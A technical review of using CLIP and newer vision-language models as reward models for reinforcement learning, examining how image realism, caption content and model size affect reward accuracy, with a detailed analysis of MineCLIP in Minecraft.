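where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds 10 points, the next 10 points take another 90,000 examples.

The pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also held in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. On a test of 290 rare concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet.

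A simulator full of uncommon laboratory instruments or robot parts could therefore produce content errors no matter how realistic it looks. But the counts combine all styles, and according to Kempf and colleagues' results, an object common in photographs may still be hard to recognize in a style in which it hardly ever appears.

Udandarao and colleagues mostly counted nouns and the names of object classes, plus some actions such as diving. From the caption "A man is wearing a hat", they would take "man" and "hat". Their results therefore provide little information about states, such as how far a door is open or whether a robot is kneeling or crouching.

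### Captions that leave out the state

CLIP can learn to distinguish two states only if the captions in its training data reflect the difference. A caption for a photograph of a car in the mountains may mention the car and the mountains, but it is unlikely to say how far up the slope the car is. Millions of realistic photographs with such captions would not teach CLIP to reward progress up a hill.

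Radford and colleagues checked whether test images had leaked into CLIP's training data. One of their tests asks in which country a photograph was taken. CLIP had trained on 21.5% of that test's images, but this raised its overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The researchers found that many of the captions did not mention the location, so CLIP had trained on those images without the information the test required.

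Missing captions would also explain why CLIP did badly both at counting rendered shapes and at judging distances in real photographs, because few people caption a picture with the number of objects or the distance to the next car. This is an inference, since Radford and colleagues did not count such captions. Some captions describe the wrong objects. Udandarao and colleagues found that image and caption shared no concepts in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in another web collection.

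Captions cover many everyday actions. CLIP correctly named 80.3% of the actions in UCF101, a collection of short videos, without training on it. "Kneeling" is an ordinary word for a visible posture, so CLIP may well have learned it from captions. But a dense reward also has to rank the postures on the way to kneeling, which have no common names.

### Recent tests with rendered and game images

Several newer studies have compared image styles, with mixed results. *GSM8K-V* (2025) presents grade-school math problems as Pixar-style pictures, which were also redrawn in realistic and Studio Ghibli styles for comparison. Realism did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4o scored 27.3% on the Pixar-style pictures and 29.7% on the realistic ones, while GLM-4.5V fell from 28.1% to 25.7%. However, the models failed on most problems in every style, so their weak reasoning may have hidden an effect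 of style.

*LaViSA* (2026) tested whether models can use an image to interpret an ambiguous sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with photorealistic images than with cartoons. The researchers suggest that photographs may be closer to its training data, but they did not test this.

Comparisons of real and synthetic images often vary the content along with the type of image. The synthetic images in *What's in Common?* (2025) were generally harder for multimodal models, but some had unusual content, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) found that models agreed with people slightly less often on photorealistic synthetic streets than on photographs, but the two sets showed different streets and had only 50 images each.

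*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison by adding color or coordinate axes to the same renderings. Color raised the average accuracy of 12 models on all five tasks where it was tested, while axes lowered it on 10 of 11. So the way a simulator draws a scene can affect accuracy a lot even when neither version looks like a photograph.

Two studies found that visual encoders pretrained on real-world images or videos did poorly on video games. *IPR-1* (2025) compared encoders for predicting what would happen next in retro games. A frozen encoder pretrained on internet videos did worst, further training on the games helped, and an encoder trained only on the games did best. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) reports that pretrained features also did poorly when used to infer a player's key presses from footage of the racing game Trackmania.

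These encoders did not learn from captions, and the tasks depend on each game's objects and rules as well as its graphics. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) suggests a different reason for weak results in some Atari games. ImageNet mostly teaches models to name a single object, so in a boxing game the agent tends to overlook its opponent, and more realistic graphics would not fix that.

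A more direct test for reward design replaces the picture with text. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), a language model wrote rewards for an agent that builds game levels, then revised them using feedback on the results. Accuracy was 0.157 when the feedback was based on a picture of the level and 0.156 when it was based on the same level as a grid of text. The game's graphics therefore do not seem to have reduced accuracy here, although both accuracies are low.

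### Recognizing objects and ranking states

Most of these studies measure recognition, which uses the cosines differently from a reward. In recognition, the model compares one image with several texts. A reward compares many images with one text. Here is an invented example with two frames of a simulated robot:

| Frame | Cosine with "kneeling" | Cosine with "crouching" | Recognized as |
|---|---|---|---|
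| Robot kneeling | 0.240 | 0.230 | kneeling |
| Robot crouching | 0.250 | 0.262 | crouching |

The model recognizes both postures correctly, but when the goal is "kneeling", the crouching robot gets a higher reward (0.250) than the kneeling one (0.240). Perhaps the robot is easier to see when it crouches, which would make that frame match any text about a robot better. Such a shift raises both of the image's scores, so it does not affect recognition, but it can make the reward higher for the wrong posture.

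Recognition can also get worse without changing the reward. If the "crouching" text scored 0.02 higher for every frame, the model would misclassify the kneeling robot as crouching, but the reward for "kneeling" would not change. A drop in recognition accuracy on drawings therefore does not show that rewards get worse by a similar amount, nor does high accuracy guarantee a useful reward.

Goal-baseline regularization makes the reward more like recognition. At full strength, the reward depends only on the difference between the image's cosines with the goal text and the baseline text. With "crouching" as the baseline, the differences in the example are 0.010 for the kneeling robot and −0.012 for the crouching one, so the kneeling robot correctly scores higher. This may partly explain why regularization helped in MountainCar.

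Recognition tests also tend to use classes that look very different, while a reward often has to detect a small change in one scene. *Same Space or Not* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Each question shows four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others, for instance because an object has moved or disappeared. The researchers picked the view whose vector was least similar to the other three. Across nine versions of CLIP, this method found the contradictory view in 19% to 22% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

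The camera position also changed between views, and this apparently affected the vectors more than the change to the object did. Computing the reward from a fixed camera would avoid this problem, but a camera that follows the robot could reintroduce it.

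## Whether larger and newer models depend less on realistic images

Larger CLIP models give more accurate rewards, but it is unclear whether they depend less on realistic images, because Rocamonde and colleagues varied model size and textures in separate experiments. The best evidence on newer models comes from *ENACT*, in which each of two multimodal models from 2025 did about equally well at four levels of image realism. But even the least realistic level showed a detailed 3D home, so the result may not hold for simulators as plain as MountainCar.

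### Model size and reward accuracy

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on the kneeling task. The smallest, RN50, was one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. The other three, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, came from the open-source project OpenCLIP and were trained on LAION-5B, a much larger collection of web images and captions than OpenAI had used. ViT-bigG-14 was the largest public CLIP model at the time. The models therefore differed in training data and computing power as well as size.

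The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and human labels fell by roughly the same amount each time the model doubled in size. But the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest, with two random seeds per model. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that they could not have predicted from the EPIC distances at which size the agent would start to succeed.

The choice of frames may explain part of this contrast. All the labeled frames came from a single training run of an agent that learned from the largest model's reward. An agent that learns from a smaller model's reward may end up in different postures, such as an odd crouch that the smaller model scores too highly. If the first agent rarely crouched that way, the error would hardly affect the smaller model's EPIC distance, but it could still ruin the second agent's training. The smaller models may therefore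 have been further from usable than their EPIC distances suggest.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also found that larger models gave better rewards. One of its two environments, Playhouse, is a simulated home in which the agent has to find an object, lift it, or put it next to another object. The other, AndroidEnv, is an emulated Android phone on which the agent has to open a particular app.

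Their reward was always 0 or 1. At each step, a CLIP model compared the current image with the goal text and with the texts of other goals from the same environment. A softmax function then turned the cosines into a probability for the goal:

$$p = \frac{e^{c_{\text{goal}}/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{c_i/\tau}},$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine between the image and text $i$, and the sum includes the goal itself. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences between the cosines count. If $p$ was above a chosen threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise the reward was 0.

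This method bases the reward on how well an image matches the goal text compared with the other texts, so a rendering error that raises the image's cosines with all the texts equally does not change $p$. In the earlier example of the two robot postures, the plain cosine gave the crouching robot the higher reward for "kneeling". With "kneeling" and "crouching" as the only goals and a temperature of 0.01, the probability of "kneeling" is 0.73 for the kneeling robot and 0.23 for the crouching one, so a threshold of 0.5 would reward only the kneeling robot. However, the reward is sparse, and the method cannot remove errors that affect some texts more than others.

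Baumli and colleagues tested models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on recorded Playhouse episodes. Larger models had a better combination of precision (the share of rewards that the agent deserved) and recall (the share of successes that earned a reward). Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also earned more of the environment's true reward. True performance stayed below what the VLM reward indicated, but the two rose together. Baumli and colleagues saw no case in which the VLM reward kept rising while true performance fell.

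Baumli and colleagues never varied the rendering, so their results do not show whether larger models tolerate a simulated look better. The rendering gap is small in the phone tasks, since an emulated screen looks much like a real one. In those tasks, wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]". They suggest that this is because web captions tend to describe what an image shows rather than the action to take.

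### Why size and realism need a joint test

An experiment on whether larger models depend less on realism would need at least two models and two renderings of the same states. Here are some invented results, in which accuracy is how often a kneeling frame scores higher than a frame of some other posture:

| | Plain images | Realistic images | Rendering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
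| Large model, if it depends on realism as much | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| Large model, if it depends on realism less | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

A large model that depends less on realistic images could be just as accurate on them as one that depends more, so only tests on plain images can distinguish the two. Rocamonde and colleagues apparently compared their four CLIP models only with the new textures and camera, which they describe as the setup for their humanoid experiments.

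"Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" does not name the CLIP model used to compare textures on the kneeling task. It was almost certainly ViT-bigG-14, because agents never learned to kneel from the smaller models' rewards. If so, realistic rendering mattered even for the largest CLIP model tested, whose agent succeeded far less often with the simulator's original textures than with more realistic ones.

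The smaller models might have had an even larger gap, but their success rates could not have shown it because they were already 0% with the new textures and could not have been lower with the old ones. EPIC distances for all four models with both sets of textures would have been more informative.

Rocamonde and colleagues listed trouble with unrealistic environments among CLIP's limitations, and they expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of these limitations. Their experiments support the general trend that such models give better rewards, but do not support this prediction.

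### Newer models at four levels of realism

*ENACT* (November 2025) tests how well multimodal models can follow a robot's household activities. The images come from the robot's own camera in BEHAVIOR, a simulator with detailed homes. There are two tasks:

- **Frame ordering:** The model sees the first image and a list of changes in the correct order, such as the fridge opening or the robot picking up a knife. It has to put the later images, which are shuffled, in the right order.
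- **Action ordering:** The model sees all the images in the correct order and has to put a shuffled list of changes in the right order.

The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of steps in the sequence that the model gets right. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 mini scored 87.5% when ordering frames in three-step sequences and 46.7% in nine-step sequences. People scored at least 92% at every length.

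For the realism experiment, the researchers showed the same questions with four versions of the images:

- **Photo-like images:** OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-1 redrew the simulator's frames as photographs. Its instructions were to change only the style and to keep the position, shape and pose of everything in the scene.
- **Path tracing:** This is the simulator's most realistic mode, which calculates how light bounces around the room.
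- **Standard ray tracing:** This is the simulator's usual mode and served as the baseline.
- **Reduced ray tracing:** The researchers switched off reflections, ambient light, the soft shading in corners and several other effects.

The researchers tested GPT-5 mini and InternVL3.5-241B, a large open-weight model. Each version had 300 questions, 50 for each combination of task and sequence length (three, six or nine steps). They compared standard ray tracing with each of the three other versions using a two-sided Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

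| Compared with standard ray tracing | Change in pairwise accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-like images | under 5 points | at least 0.2 |
| Path tracing | under 5 points | at least 0.2 |
| Reduced ray tracing | under 5 points | at least 0.2 |

These limits hold for both models and both tasks. A p-value of 0.2 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in one experiment out of five, so none of the changes was statistically significant. But raising the camera by half a meter lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy at frame ordering by 13 points, and a fisheye lens or a much wider view also reduced accuracy significantly.

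The robot's color did not matter much either. Making the robot white, giving it a human skin tone, and changing its color at random from frame to frame each changed accuracy by less than 5 points. By contrast, recoloring the kneeling humanoid helped a great deal, but Rocamonde and colleagues also recolored the background and used CLIP to compute the reward.

InternVL3.5 also answered 960 questions about real videos from a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace. Its pairwise accuracy was similar to its accuracy in the simulator:

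| Steps | Frame ordering, simulator | Frame ordering, real video | Action ordering, simulator | Action ordering, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.8% | 80.0% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 45.9% | 49.0% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

Averaged over lengths from three to ten steps, the model did about 4 points better at frame ordering and 5 points better at action ordering with real videos. Rendering could explain this small gap, but the real videos also showed different scenes and activities, which may have been easier.

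The researchers conclude that the models are limited mainly by their ability to reason about many steps, not by the realism of the images. The sharp drop in performance on longer sequences supports this. However, most of GPT-5's errors were missing a change or reporting one that had not happened, and these could be errors of perception as well as reasoning.

### What the ordering test could miss

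A rendering gap of a few points could easily have gone undetected. Each version of the images had only 150 questions per task. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so only differences above about 9 points would be statistically significant. Consistent with this estimate, raising the camera lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy at action ordering by 6 points, which was not significant.

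The researchers could have made the test more sensitive by comparing scores on the same question across renderings. They treated the versions as unrelated samples because the models had answered each question in a separate session. But a hard question is likely to be hard in every rendering, and a paired comparison removes this variation in difficulty. If scores on the same question had a correlation of 0.6 between two renderings, pairing would reduce the standard error from 4.6 to 2.9 points.

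A difference of a few points may be enough to affect an agent's training, as the comparison of CLIP sizes suggests. An agent also seeks out the states with the highest rewards, including any that the model scores too highly, so the model's errors can come up more often in training than in a fixed set of questions.

*ENACT* reports that image generators, which produced the photo-like images, often get the fine structure of robot arms wrong, especially the gripper, and misread what the robot is doing. The prompt included detailed rules to reduce such errors, but any that remained could have canceled out a benefit from realism. Path tracing does not have this problem, and it made no significant difference either.

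Putting frames in order also differs from rewarding them. *ENACT* uses only frames in which something has visibly changed, such as a door that is now open, and the new state has to last at least 1.3 seconds. A dense reward has to rank frames that differ much less, and a flat or blurry rendering might hide the difference. A model that sees a whole sequence in the same style can also compare the images with each other, whereas a CLIP reward scores each image separately.

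The biggest limitation is the narrow range of realism tested. Even with reduced ray tracing, a fridge still has a realistic shape and surface. The experiment did not include flat colors or simple outlines, which would have been closer to MountainCar, and it did not test CLIP or an older multimodal model. The results suggest that GPT-5 mini and InternVL3.5 do not need the realism lost by reducing ray tracing, but whether they need less realism than earlier models did remains untested.

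### Photo-matched scenes for robot-control models

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* also compares more and less realistic versions of a simulator, but with vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. In each episode, a robot arm has to answer a question by putting a cube on one of two pictures, for instance on the person who is smiling more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested three models with the simulator's raw images and with photo-matched ones, which had real backgrounds and more realistic textures:

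| Model | Images | Emotion | Attribute | Color | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | raw | 48% | 52% | 86% | 62% |
| OpenVLA | photo-matched | 48% | 51% | 89% | 64% |
| $\pi_0$ | raw | 50% | 48% | 86% | 51% |
| $\pi_0$ | photo-matched | 51% | 50% | 86% | 49% |
| Magma | raw | 71% | 63% | 90% | 79% |
| Magma | photo-matched | 72% | 63% | 89% | 81% |

No difference is larger than 3 points, which is well within what chance could produce in categories of 300 episodes. But in five of the twelve comparisons, the model's accuracy was close to chance with both kinds of image, so those comparisons could not have revealed a rendering gap. The other seven are more informative, especially Magma's, because it did better than chance in all four categories.

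The experiment also presumably kept the most important part of the scene, the two answer pictures, the same in both versions, because they came from existing image collections. The table, the robot and the background did change. A reward model, however, has to judge the simulated scene itself.

Although photo-matching made little difference, the models were sensitive to other changes in how the scene looked. Reducing the light by 30% lowered Magma's score on emotions from 72% to 64% and OpenVLA's score on shapes from 64% to 54%. Making the answer pictures 40% larger lowered OpenVLA's score on colors from 89% to 71%.

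*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these models, $\pi_0$, by replaying a real robot's movements in a realistic simulator and comparing which parts of the real and simulated images the model relied on. The two attention patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 would mean they matched exactly. This suggests that the model processed both kinds of image similarly. But a model can attend to the right part of an image and still misinterpret it, and the comparison did not include a plainer simulator.

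### Newer models in plainer simulators

*VoLo* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, gives the clearest sign that newer vision models still have trouble with plain rendering. The system uses models such as GroundingDINO and SAM3 to find or outline objects from a text description, and Molmo2 to point to places in an image. These models were trained almost entirely on real-world images. They worked on path-traced images from Isaac Sim, which also renders *ENACT*'s scenes, but failed on scenes from MuJoCo, which Rocamonde and colleagues used for the humanoid.

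The researchers saw the same three kinds of failure in several collections of MuJoCo scenes, so they attribute the failures to the renderer rather than to the objects in any one collection. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because they did not render the same scene with both renderers, and the MuJoCo collections could share other features, such as simpler object models. The vision-language models were also tested on finding objects rather than on rewarding progress, although a model that cannot find the cup is unlikely to judge well whether the robot has lifted it.

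The results of *VoLo* and *ENACT* are compatible if realism matters only up to a certain level. Standard ray tracing may be realistic enough for a model to recognize everything in the scene, in which case better lighting adds little. MuJoCo's simpler images may fall below that level. The level probably depends on the model and the task, since CartPole's very plain drawing was enough for CLIP.

More realistic rendering can still be useful for other reasons. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared vision-language-action models trained on simulated images at three quality settings, the lowest of which had no ray tracing. Higher quality improved performance on real robots. This result concerns the sim-to-real gap, not the accuracy of a reward.

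*GoalLadder* (2025) notes that VLM rewards tend to be noisy, which researchers often attribute to a mismatch between the models' training data and the environments. No one appears to have tested this explanation by having a recent multimodal model reward the same task in a plain and a realistic rendering. MountainCar would be an easy place to start, because the model would only have to score the car at a range of positions, with and without textures. Researchers could then compare the two reward landscapes before training an agent.

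## MineCLIP, a reward model trained on Minecraft videos

Researchers can train a VLM on images from the world in which the agent will act, instead of making the simulator look more like the VLM's original training images. The founding example of this in-domain training is MineCLIP, which Linxi Fan and colleagues built in 2022 for MineDojo, a framework for training agents in the video game Minecraft. They retrained part of CLIP on gameplay videos from YouTube. Agents rewarded by unmodified CLIP scored 0% on all eight tasks that had an exact test of success, while agents rewarded by MineCLIP reached 83.5% on hunting a cow and 80.5% on fighting a spider. But the videos also taught the model about the game's objects, vocabulary and movements, so the improvement does not measure the rendering gap.

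### From YouTube videos to training pairs

Minecraft is a 3D game set in a world made of blocks. Players gather materials, keep animals, fight monsters and build things, and many of them upload gameplay videos in which they talk about what they are doing. MineCLIP's developers collected more than 730,000 of these videos, which contain 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcripts. They left out videos that were shorter than a minute, had fewer than 100 views or were age-restricted.

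Much of what a player says has little to do with the picture, so the developers searched for useful moments in four steps:

1. They listed the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items.
2. They searched the transcripts for these names and kept 640,000 passages.
3. They extended each passage to between 16 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). CLIP's text encoder cannot read more than 77.
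4. They picked a random moment within the passage and cut out a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around it.

The clips add up to at most 2,800 hours, or about 1% of the footage. A matching passage shows only that the player mentioned a cow at about that time. The cow may have been off screen, or the player may have been talking about a plan for later. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) built a cleaner dataset from the same videos and introduced a later model called CLIP4MC.

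### How MineCLIP scores a clip

CLIP scores one image at a time. MineCLIP scores a window of 16 frames, because some activities are hard to recognize from a single frame. The calculation has four parts:

- **Image encoder:** CLIP's image encoder turns each frame into a vector of 512 numbers.
- **Aggregator:** This part combines the 16 vectors into one.
- **Adapter:** Two small extra layers adjust the combined vector. They start out changing almost nothing.
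- **Text encoder:** CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the model computes its cosine with the clip's vector.

MineCLIP comes in two versions with different aggregators. The average version takes the mean of the 16 vectors, so it gives the same score to a clip played forward and backward. The attention version uses a small transformer, which can weigh the frames against each other and take their order into account. This version is slower, but MineCLIP's developers found that it generally gave a better reward.

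MineCLIP's training objective is contrastive, like CLIP's. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between clip $i$ and transcript $j$ in a batch of $B$ pairs. The loss for clip $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{c_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the same softmax that Baumli and colleagues used to compare a goal with other goals. Here it is the probability that the model assigns to the clip's own transcript, and the loss is small when this probability is close to 1.

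Here is an invented example with a clip of a player milking a cow, a batch of three pairs and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01:

| | Cosine with "milk from this cow" | Cosine with "shear the sheep" | Cosine with "dig down here" | Probability of the right transcript | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| After training | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

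Every pair in MineCLIP's training batches came from Minecraft, so telling them apart required finer distinctions than in CLIP's training, such as between a boxy cow and a boxy sheep. The batches were much smaller than CLIP's, though, with 64 pairs on each of eight processors.

MineCLIP started from OpenAI's published CLIP weights, and training changed only the last two layers of each encoder and the new parts. Training made two passes over the 640,000 pairs. The image encoder's early layers, which mostly respond to simple features such as edges and textures, stayed the same as CLIP's. So the game's appearance did not prevent these layers from extracting information that the later layers could use. It could still have caused errors in CLIP's original later layers, which produce the vector that CLIP compares with the text.

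### Turning the score into a reward

During an agent's training, MineCLIP scores the agent's latest 16 frames against the goal text and several other texts. For the goal "milk a cow", the others might be "shear a sheep", "hunt a cow" and "hunt a sheep". A softmax gives the probability $P_G$ that the goal is the text that fits. With $N$ texts in total, the reward is

$$r = \max\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right).$$

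Guessing among four texts would give a probability of 0.25, so a clip with $P_G = 0.70$ gets a reward of 0.45 and a clip with $P_G = 0.15$ gets a reward of 0.

This formula worked for animals and monsters, which move around. For motionless targets such as a portal, agents learned to stare at the target from a distance, since that already earned a reward at every step. The developers therefore used the change in probability for the creative tasks described below:

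$$r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}.$$

Over an episode these changes add up to the last probability minus the first (ignoring discounting), so standing still and staring earns nothing.

The choice of formula mattered enormously. In this comparison, the MineCLIP model was the same throughout, and only the formula changed:

| Task | Probability above guessing | Plain probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
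| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

An agent can therefore fail completely at hunting cows even when its reward model is good enough for an 83.5% success rate. Inferring from a 0% success rate that a model cannot interpret the images is therefore risky.

On the tasks with an exact test, the agent also received a reward for completing the task, so MineCLIP's score only had to guide it toward completion. On the creative tasks, MineCLIP's score was the only reward.

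### Results on the eight tasks with exact tests

The developers trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, combined with self-imitation, in which an agent also learns to copy its own best attempts. They trained one agent for each group of four tasks, repeated the training with three random seeds, and tested each agent in 200 episodes per task.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention version | Unmodified CLIP |
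|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% ± 37.1 | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% ± 7.1 | 0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% ± 9.1 | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% ± 4.1 | 0% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% ± 13.0 | 0% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% ± 10.6 | 0% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% ± 2.3 | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0% |

The success reward alone gave 47.8% on the spider task, so adding CLIP's signal seems to have hurt performance. The developers conclude that CLIP was misleading and suspect this is because Minecraft's creatures look so different from real ones.

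A reward can easily be worse than no reward. Suppose CLIP gives the agent 0.1 per step for looking at a patch of grass. With the developers' discount factor of 0.99, collecting this forever gives a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If the success reward is smaller than that, the agent earns more by looking at the grass than by fighting the spider. The developers do not report the size of the success reward they combined with MineCLIP's or CLIP's score.

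They also do not explicitly say that the CLIP-rewarded agents received the success reward. The claim that CLIP was worse than no guidance makes sense only if those agents did, because otherwise the comparison would be between a reward that includes the true goal and one that does not.

There were only three seeds, but the difference on the spider task is unlikely to come from one lucky run. A single run can add at most 33.3 points to an average over three, so an average of 47.8% means that at least two of the agents trained on the success reward alone sometimes beat the spider, while none of the three CLIP-rewarded agents did.

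MineCLIP also did well against hand-written rewards, which used simulator information such as the distance to the nearest cow. It beat them on three of the eight tasks. The difference across tasks was not significant (paired t-test, p = 0.40), but a test on only eight tasks could have missed a fairly large difference.

### How much of the result depends on the training method

*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) reports very different results with the MineCLIP reward. The agents successfully hunted cows in 3.8% of episodes, sheep in 5.3%, pigs in 2.3% and chickens in none. They also received a success reward, which on its own led to success rates between 0% and 2.5%.

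The reward model was the same attention version, so the difference must come from the rest of the setup. Jiang and Lu used PPO without self-imitation, a simpler set of actions, a separate agent for each animal, and episodes of at most 200 steps. It is unclear which of these mattered most, but MineCLIP's developers found that self-imitation greatly improved training.

They also reported that an agent starting from scratch with MineCLIP's reward never managed to hunt a pig, while an agent that had already learned 12 other tasks succeeded 46.0% of the time with the same reward and amount of practice.

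The large spread between seeds supports the same conclusion. The original agents milked a cow in 64.5% of episodes on average, with a spread of 37.1 points. The developers later trained a single agent for all 12 tasks by having it copy successful attempts from earlier training, and it milked cows in 91.5% of episodes. It sheared sheep in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 12.1% for the original agents. MineCLIP's reward had been good enough to produce successful attempts, but the original agents often did not learn to repeat them.

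CLIP's 0% may likewise understate how informative its scores were. On the eight tasks with exact tests, the developers report only how well the agents learned. They could have compared the scores directly, for example by checking how often each model scored a successful hunt higher than a failed one.

### What the CLIP baseline saw

The paper's appendix describes MineCLIP's processing in detail but does not explain how unmodified CLIP handled the 16 frames. Averaging the frames' vectors would be the obvious choice, since it requires no training, but scoring only the latest frame would also work. Without this information, it is hard to tell how much MineCLIP gained from training on the videos and how much from processing the frames together.

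A similar question is how the developers fitted the frames to CLIP, which normally takes square images of 224 by 224 pixels, while MineCLIP takes frames of 160 by 256. For MineCLIP, they adjusted the part of the encoder that represents positions in the image and then retrained the last layers at the new size. If they gave CLIP the same wide frames, it had to process an unfamiliar format without retraining. Resizing the frames to a square would have distorted the animals, and cropping them would have removed the edges of the scene.

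The goal texts may also have suited MineCLIP better. "Hunt a cow" resembles what a player might say in a video, whereas Baumli and colleagues trained better agents with CLIP when they worded the goal like a web caption. MineCLIP's developers do not mention trying other wordings for the baseline.

### CLIP's image encoder could tell the animals apart

CLIP's image encoder picks up enough about the game's animals to guide an agent, so an inability to recognize them does not explain why CLIP failed as a reward. In a MineCLIP experiment on generalizing to new surroundings, agents received the game's images through the unmodified encoder and learned by imitation instead of from a CLIP reward. In familiar surroundings, they milked cows in 90.0% of episodes, hunted cows in 72.7% and beat spiders in 79.5%.

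To milk a cow, the agent had to find it among sheep and pigs, and an attempt failed unless the agent acted on the correct animal. The agent's other inputs, such as its position, its direction and the blocks right next to it, would not reveal where the cow was, so the vectors from CLIP's encoder must have contained information about the animals. CLIP probably did not connect this information with the word "cow" reliably enough. In the original tests of CLIP on rendered shapes and street photographs, the image features also contained more information than text matching revealed.

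The same experiment provides the closest thing to a change of rendering. The developers tested the agents in 27 combinations of unfamiliar terrain, weather and lighting:

| Task | MineCLIP's encoder, familiar | MineCLIP's encoder, unfamiliar | CLIP's encoder, familiar | CLIP's encoder, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 64.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 16.7% |
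| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 62.1% | 79.5% | 54.2% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 39.9% | 50.2% | 30.8% |

The agents with CLIP's encoder lost more on every task. Training on varied footage may have made MineCLIP's encoder less sensitive to how the surroundings look. However, the agents with MineCLIP's encoder had learned through trial and error as well as imitation, which could also have made them more robust. The test measured how well the agents acted, not how accurately either model would have rewarded them.

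### Agreement with people on the creative tasks

Four of the tasks had no exact test of success: finding a Nether portal (a gateway to another world in the game), finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpets on a floor. For each task, people put together 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. The developers averaged a model's score over each attempt and used a clustering algorithm to split these averages into a high group and a low group. They counted an attempt as a success if its average score was above the midpoint between the two groups' means.

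They compared these verdicts with the human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, average | Unmodified CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
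| Lay carpets | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |

Flipping a coin would score about 50 on such a set, and calling every attempt a success would score 67. CLIP was therefore no better than guessing for portals and carpets, but it was almost perfect for oceans. MineCLIP's developers suggest that CLIP did well on oceans and holes because their textures resemble real ones.

Graphics alone can't easily explain the contrast between tasks, since the same program draws the portals and the oceans. A large blue surface still looks like water when it is made of blocks. A Nether portal has no real counterpart, so CLIP could have learned about it only from pictures of the game, and the portal result looks more like a content error. Carpets are ordinary, but successful and failed attempts both take place in a house with a floor and may differ only by a few thin colored squares.

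A reward model can score finished attempts accurately and still be a poor training signal for an agent. The attention version of MineCLIP matched human judgments perfectly on the task of finding an ocean, yet agents trained with its reward succeeded in only 33.4% of episodes, with a spread of 45.6 points between seeds. Every frame without water may get about the same low score, which would not help an agent in the middle of a forest choose which way to walk.

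MineCLIP agreed less well with people on five more complicated activities. The attention version scored 95.9 for riding a minecart and 91.4 for building a fence, but 63.7 for building a house. The average version scored 37.4 for the house, below CLIP's 52.9. These tests used segments of YouTube videos, so they did not include the added difficulty of simulator images.

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) independently tested MineCLIP by comparing its choices with those of expert players on 236 pairs of recordings, each pair showing the same task. MineCLIP's F1 score averaged 34.6, with 73 for mining and 0 for exploring. The exploring score is surprising given MineCLIP's earlier results on finding portals and oceans. However, the recordings in *MCU* came from a wider range of tasks, and choosing the better of two imperfect attempts may be harder than separating success from failure.

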